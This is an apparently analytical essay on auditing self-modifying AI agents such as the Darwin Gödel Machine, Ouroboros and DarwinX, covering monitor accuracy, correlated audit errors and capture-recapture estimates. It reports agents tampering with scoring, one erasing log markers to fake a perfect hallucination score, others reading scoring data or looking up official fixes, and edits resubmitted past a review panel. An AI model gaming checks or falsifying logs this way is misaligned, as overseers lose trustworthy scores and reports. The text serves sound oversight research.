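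Natural edits may also be easier or harder to judge than planted ones. Many are routine, such as fixing a typo, and should rarely cause an alarm. Others are ambiguous, which the planted pairs were designed not to be. For example, several Darwin Gödel Machine agents learned to make a second attempt when the first produced an empty patch. An auditor could reasonably see this as an improvement or, if the rules allow only one attempt, as a violation. The planted tampering also imitates cases that people had already recognized, so the test provides little evidence about kinds that nobody has noticed.

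METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent records for testing monitors. MALT contains 103 natural examples of agents bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints, and 1,505 runs in which METR had instructed a model to misbehave. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs with false alarms held to 5%. But METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and the natural ones lack variety, and it considers a high score on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

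The reported rate may also be too low for some systems, because Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering. Luna is closely related to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the planted edits, so it may have recognized those edits more easily than natural ones.

The best remedy is for people to check a random sample of the findings. Wang and colleagues inspected some of Luna's predictions by hand for this purpose, but the posted paper does not report how many they inspected or what share they confirmed, and again refers to the supplement. The sample need not be large. If reviewers confirmed 40 of 50 findings drawn at random from the 774, the share of all findings that were real tampering would probably be between 67% and 89%. Reviewers would also need to inspect some unflagged iterations to estimate how much tampering Luna missed.

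*Hearsay* (2026), an audit of the records that agent harnesses keep, reports the limits of its human check, so readers can judge how far to trust the result. Language models made the original judgments, and two people then re-judged 33 of them without seeing the models' answers. They agreed on 26 (78.8%), just below the preregistered target of 80%. The study also discloses that the sample included none of the 32 judgments it focuses on most. A model from a second company repeated the whole audit.

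### Early edits in the final agents

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of each system's best agent and counted the findings introduced along the way. The final hyperagents had an average of 5.2 findings and the final Darwin Gödel Machine agents 3.5. Some of these were introduced within the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. The final AFlow agents had 0.3 on average. The ADAS records do not contain enough information to reconstruct a lineage.

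The Darwin Gödel Machine's lenient acceptance rule does little to stop a faulty or malicious edit from surviving. If one change adds both a useful tool and a faulty record-keeping rule, descendants will inherit both. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) acknowledges that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in an agent's descendants. Its experiments ran in isolated containers without network access, but did not include a dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

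However, surviving 80 iterations is less remarkable than it sounds, because the edit may have gone through only two further rounds of editing. Each iteration adds one agent somewhere in a branching archive, so an agent from iteration 8 could be the grandparent of the final winner.

The totals don't show that tampering helped these agents win. The average Darwin Gödel Machine iteration had 1.18 findings, so a lineage of three edits would be expected to have about 3.5. To test whether tampering helps, researchers would have to compare the rate of findings in winning lineages with the rate in the rest of the archive. Wang and colleagues call the surviving findings "active," but don't explain how they confirmed that later edits left the flagged code in place.

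The Darwin Gödel Machine's average also rests on very little data. The system's released logs cover six runs, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), but four are ablations. That leaves one run on each of two benchmarks, so the average of 3.5 probably comes from seven findings in two lineages.

### Why a finding does not measure a false gain

The hyperagents' improvement was probably not mostly fake, even though Luna flagged nearly three-quarters of their iterations, because Zhang and colleagues did not let the improver change the evaluator or the task data and used the test tasks only for final scoring. The roughly 250 findings that Luna placed in the evaluation category therefore cannot be changes to the official evaluator.

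Some of them may concern the score-tracking tools that the improvers built for themselves. A mistake there could mislead later edits but could not raise the official score. Others may be ordinary work that resembles tampering. The hyperagents had to judge papers and write reward functions, so the task may require edits that change how the agent assigns judgments or rewards. Luna could read only the change and the original files, which may not have made clear which scoring code counted toward the official result.

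A fixed evaluator does not rule out false gains, though. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the training score. In a separate experiment on hallucination with the Darwin Gödel Machine, they wanted agents to stop claiming to have used tools that they had not used. The check relied on special markers in the agent's log. One agent left the check unchanged but got a perfect score by removing the markers from the log.

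Findings can therefore affect a score in very different ways. The removed markers produced an entirely false result. A missing entry in a log that nobody reads has no effect, and a bug that loses correct answers makes the agent look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues' labels put all three in the same count. A lack of findings does not prove that a lineage improved either, because its reported gain can still come from lucky selection.

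Measuring how much of a reported gain is false requires rescoring the final agent with an evaluator it could never alter, using outputs it cannot falsify. Suppose an agent starts at 40% and its own harness reports 60% at the end of the run, but it scores 52% on that evaluator. Eight of the 20 points it appeared to gain were false. Deleting the flagged edit and measuring the drop would not give this answer, because the edit may also contain useful code and later edits may depend on it.

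*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a design of this kind. Its agents repeatedly revise a program while seeing only a substitute score that is easy to compute, and the researchers evaluate the program on held-out real tasks. The study covers thousands of runs with three leading models, on GPU code and algorithms. It measures improvement in the programs that agents write rather than in their harnesses, but the same comparison would work for a harness. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it would mean rescoring the first agent and the two final ones.

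## Ouroboros and DarwinX and the use of two audits together

A reviewer who reads an edit may not foresee what the agent will do with it. The evaluations of Ouroboros and DarwinX, two systems from August 2026, therefore also covered the agents' runs. Ouroboros, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, submits each change to a panel of language models, and its developers later audited its benchmark runs. DarwinX, a Salesforce system for evolving harnesses, used a program to flag suspicious runs and a language model to judge the flagged ones.

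### How Ouroboros reviews a change

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe an agent that keeps its prompts, tools and core code in a version-controlled repository. A proposed change goes through these steps:

1. The agent stages the change, which fixes the exact text it wants to add and remove.
2. A program runs simple checks, for example on version numbers and file sizes.
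3. The system computes a fingerprint of the staged text, a short code that would almost certainly differ if a single character changed.
4. A panel of language models reviews the change against a written constitution. In one setting, another model also reads the whole repository for effects elsewhere.
5. The system computes the fingerprint again. It aborts the change if the two fingerprints differ, and it cannot record a clean pass if too few reviewers responded.

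Without the fingerprint, the agent could get approval for a harmless version and then add a line before adopting it. Any new write cancels the earlier review, even if it only corrects a typo. The record also includes the agent's model settings, because the same code can behave differently with another model. These checks prove that the reviewers saw the text the agent adopted, but not that they understood it.

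The reviewers may also make similar judgments. According to the April 2026 README of Joi Lab's *Ouroboros* software, the panel has three places, which two different models or even a single model may fill when there is only one model provider. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. The review code is also in the repository that the agent edits. The most permissive setting allows changes even to protected files if the panel approves.

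The longest-running public copy of the agent, called Hope, made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself in 161 days. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of such attempts, but that rate does not measure how often the panel is right. The agent can also resubmit a blocked edit in a new form. If a panel misses a quarter of all faults and judges each draft independently, a fault that the agent never repairs has a 68% chance of passing within four attempts. This calculation is a reason to count retries, but it is not an estimate for Hope, because real drafts should improve in response to objections.

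### What the run audits corrected

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Ouroboros with Claude Opus 5 made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks and succeeded in 387 of 445, or 86.97%. An audit of the runs found one success that the agent had not earned. The task was to build a system that publishes files from a Git repository on a website, but the agent had instead put content directly in the website's folder, which the benchmark's test accepted. Razzhigaev and colleagues asked the benchmark's maintainers to score the attempt as a failure, which lowers the result to 386 successes, or 86.74%.

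The correction is much smaller than the score's standard error of about 1.6 points. The team reports that the corrected score is about two standard errors above the best earlier result, 83.8% for Claude Code with Fable 5. That comparison treats the 83.8% as exact. If it has a similar error, the lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. The two agents also used different models.

The audit mattered more on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. Each task's identifier revealed which later version of the project contained the official fix, and both Ouroboros and OpenAI's Codex sometimes found that fix through web searches or the project's history. The team removed every task on which either agent had reached the solution, leaving 655 that both had attempted with the same model. Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference of about eight tasks (p = 0.40). According to the team,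 the filter reversed the conclusion suggested by the raw scores.

Removing a task for both agents keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the result as parity. The 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from about four points worse than Codex to about one and a half points better, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

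None of these scores shows that self-modification helped. The team switched it off for all five benchmarks and ran frozen versions of the agent, which makes the results easier to reproduce. But no ablation compares a frozen version with an earlier or unevolved one. The closest comparison is with Codex, and Ouroboros had no advantage over it. Since the repository keeps old versions, the team could run an early one and the frozen one with the same model and budget. A higher score for the frozen version would show that the harness had improved, though some of the gain might come from changes that people wrote.

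The panel judged individual changes, while the run audits covered runs of a finished version that contained many changes. Nobody traced the website shortcut to a particular edit, and it may have come from the model alone. A dual audit of one edit would send the edit to the panel and then compare runs from before and after it.

### Flagged runs in DarwinX

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares evolved and unevolved harnesses on the same frozen model. The system keeps an archive of harness versions. A new version can enter the line of successors if its total gain over its parent is positive and its losses on individual tasks add up to no more than a set limit. It must then pass further tests before it may guide later edits.

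The audit of WebArena-Infinity, a set of simulated web applications such as an email client and an invoicing tool, produced the most findings. The harness evolved on 300 synthetic tasks scored by a language model. The team then froze it and tested it on 1,260 other tasks scored by programs. The agent controls the browser by writing JavaScript, so it can also tamper with an application's data or look for the hidden scoring code.

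The run audit had two stages. First, a program traced what the agent's code read and changed, and flagged runs that appeared to use forbidden routes. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the flagged runs by the same written rules, cleared false alarms, and left unresolved cases for people to judge. The audit-clean score counts a confirmed violation as a failure, even if the agent completed the task.

| Measure | Unevolved harness | Evolved harness |
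|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Audit-clean score | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| Invalid runs | 293 | 17 |
| Invalid runs that had counted as successes | 120 | 17 |

The audit raised the measured gain from 41.4 to 49.5 points because it disqualified more of the unevolved agent's successes than the evolved agent's. The extra eight points reflect better compliance with the rules but not necessarily greater ability, since the unevolved agent might have completed some of those 120 tasks legitimately if the shortcuts had not been available.

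Most of the 293 invalid runs involved access to scoring data or to files on the host computer, and both kinds of violation disappeared after evolution. The only remaining violations were direct edits to an application's stored data, which numbered 15 before evolution and 17 after it.

The unevolved harness was also a weak starting point for browser tasks. It scored 95.8% on one medical-records application but 20.0% on a related one for prescriptions. Browser Use, a standard browser harness, scored 86.1% with the same model. Zhang and colleagues did not audit Browser Use's runs, so the fairest comparison uses raw scores, on which the evolved harness led by 8.3 points.

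### Why DarwinX offers no causal breakdown

Zhang and colleagues say that the audit establishes "behavioral co-improvement, not a causal decomposition." Capability and compliance rose together, but several things could have caused both increases. Evolution added four skills that tell the agent to state exactly what must be true when a task is done and then check that it is. Guards in the harness also blocked some known shortcuts while the agent worked.

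Evolution also changed the rules in the agent's prompt. The original prompt restricted the agent to the visible interface. The evolved prompt lets it call the application's update functions if no visible control works, and the audit accepts such calls. The agent may therefore have stopped using forbidden routes partly because it now had a permitted alternative.

The search selected the skills and the new prompt together, so the total gain cannot be divided between them. A factorial ablation could test the old and new prompts with and without the skills, keeping the guards the same. A separate comparison with the guards on and off would measure the effect of the guards.

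The Terminal-Bench results have a similar limit. With GPT-5.5, evolution raised the score from 75.5% to 83.2% on the same tasks that guided the search. An audit of the 370 successful attempts flagged two. One was a false alarm, and in the other the agent had read an answer in a published README. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but their reported score still includes the attempt, and removing it would lower the score to 82.9%. On 41 unseen tasks from another terminal benchmark, the evolved harness solved 28 and the unevolved one 25 (p = 0.45).

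### What a second audit adds

Suppose an audit misses 25% of faulty edits and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones, close to the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6 Luna on planted edits. A developer adds a second audit with the same rates. The chance that a fault escapes both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each audit misses 25% of faults and their errors are independent, both audits miss 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of faults. If the second audit misses half of the faults that the first one missed, both miss 0.25 × 0.50, or 12.5%. The second audit still helps, but twice as many faults get through as when the errors are independent.

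The false-alarm rate depends on how the developer combines the two verdicts. If one alarm is enough to reject an edit, the rate rises to 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, because a harmless edit must pass both audits. If rejection requires both alarms, false alarms almost disappear, but many more faults pass.

| Rule | Faults missed | Harmless edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | 25% | 6% |
| Either alarm rejects, independent errors | 6.25% | 11.6% |
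| Either alarm rejects, half of the first audit's misses shared | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| Both alarms needed, independent errors | 43.75% | 0.4% |

Among 1,000 edits, 100 of them faulty, one audit catches 75 faults and rejects 54 harmless edits. Under the either-alarm rule, which rejects an edit if either audit flags it, a second independent audit catches about 19 more faults and rejects about 51 more harmless edits. If the second audit also misses half of the faults the first one missed, it catches only 12 or 13 more. Whether the second audit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does and how good the rejected edits are. Sending edits to a person when the audits disagree avoids losing some of the harmless ones.

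The table assumes that the two audits raise false alarms independently. If they tend to flag the same harmless edits, the either-alarm rule rejects fewer than 11.6% of harmless edits. The table also assumes that both audits test for the same faults, so it does not apply to the capability and security audits of the banking agents, which measured different properties.

DarwinX's audit of browser runs is closer to the rule that both audits must flag a run before it counts as a violation. The model reviewed only runs that the program had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find violations the program had missed. The true number of violations could therefore be higher than the 17 that remained after both stages. Giving the model a random sample of unflagged runs would show roughly how many the program missed.

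### Where shared errors come from

Two audits can miss the same fault because both use similar models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relations between short texts, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.33 and 0.39 on the three datasets. In the example above, sharing half of the misses corresponds to a correlation of 0.33. Kohli converts the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

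effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Three reviewers with equally correlated errors would be equivalent to about 1.7. These figures are only a rough guide to code review, because Kohli's task was not fault-finding, but they are a reason not to treat three approvals as three independent pieces of evidence.

Repeated readings by the same model catch fewer faults than independent readings would. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave a model faulty programs that had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the faults on average. Eight readings caught 30.0%, whereas eight independent readings at the same rate would have caught about 60%. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

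Using a different model for the second review can help, though the gain may come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from its being different. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found.

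Audits also share errors when they use the same evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed markers from its log could have deceived every audit that relied on that log. Dong tested a similar weakness with scientific reports. A program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their result files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the report, results and log contained the same false result. A model caught 23 of those 25, apparently because it could judge whether the result made sense.

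An edit that memorizes the answers to a set of tasks will pass two audits that both use those tasks, even if one audit runs a program and the other asks a model. In DarwinX, the program and the model also followed the same written rules, so a harmful action that the rules permit would pass both audits.

Even audits with nothing in common would miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Suppose both audits always catch the obvious half of all faults, and each independently misses half of the rest. Each then misses 25% of all faults, and both miss the same 12.5%, as in the example of shared misses. In Kohli's study, however, shared difficulty explained only a minority of the panel's shortfall, at least when Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed.

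Combining different kinds of audit looks more promising. Dong planted faults in 140 datasets and checked them with both a model and a program based on the data's documentation. The program flagged 92 and the model 65. Together they flagged 112, just under the 114 expected if their errors were independent. The program raised no false alarms on clean data, so the pair's false-alarm rate was the same as the model's, 2.9%. This is one study of one kind of fault, but it supports running both a program and a model on everything, instead of using the program to select what the model checks.

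### Measuring the overlap with planted faults

Developers can measure how many faults two audits both miss by planting known faults in real edits, running both audits on every edit, and counting the faults that each audit misses and those that both miss. This overlap can't be calculated from the separate accuracy of each audit.

Suppose the developers plant 200 faults. The first audit misses 50, and the second misses 25 of those 50. The second audit's miss rate on these faults is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%. If the errors were independent, the rate would be about 25%, so the developers can conclude that the errors overlap more than they would by chance. With only 40 planted faults and the same proportions, the second audit would miss five of the ten faults that the first missed. The interval would run from about 19% to 81%, and the developers could not rule out independence.

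Wang and colleagues gave the same planted edits to several models, so their records should allow this calculation, although they report only each model's separate results. Their matched harmless edits would also show how much the models' false alarms overlap. Those edits need checking first, because in two of Dong's studies some of the model's apparent false alarms turned out to be real defects in supposedly clean items.

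Planted faults should also vary in kind and difficulty, because an average detection rate can hide a kind of fault that both audits always miss. They should not all come from a model related to one of the auditors.

Another method estimates how many natural faults remain without knowing the total in advance. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, software inspectors borrowed it from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. If two audits find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

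N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In Dong's data study, the two lists had 92 and 65 entries, with 45 in common. The formula gives about 132 faults, fairly close to the actual 140, because the errors were almost independent.

The estimate is too low when the audits share blind spots. Suppose an agent's edits contain 1,000 faults, each audit finds 750, and both miss the same 125. The lists then have 625 faults in common and 875 in total. The formula estimates 900 faults, so the developers would think that 25 were still unfound when there were 125. False alarms that appear on only one list make the estimate too high. People therefore need to confirm the findings before applying the formula, and the developers need planted faults to tell whether the audits are independent enough to trust the result.
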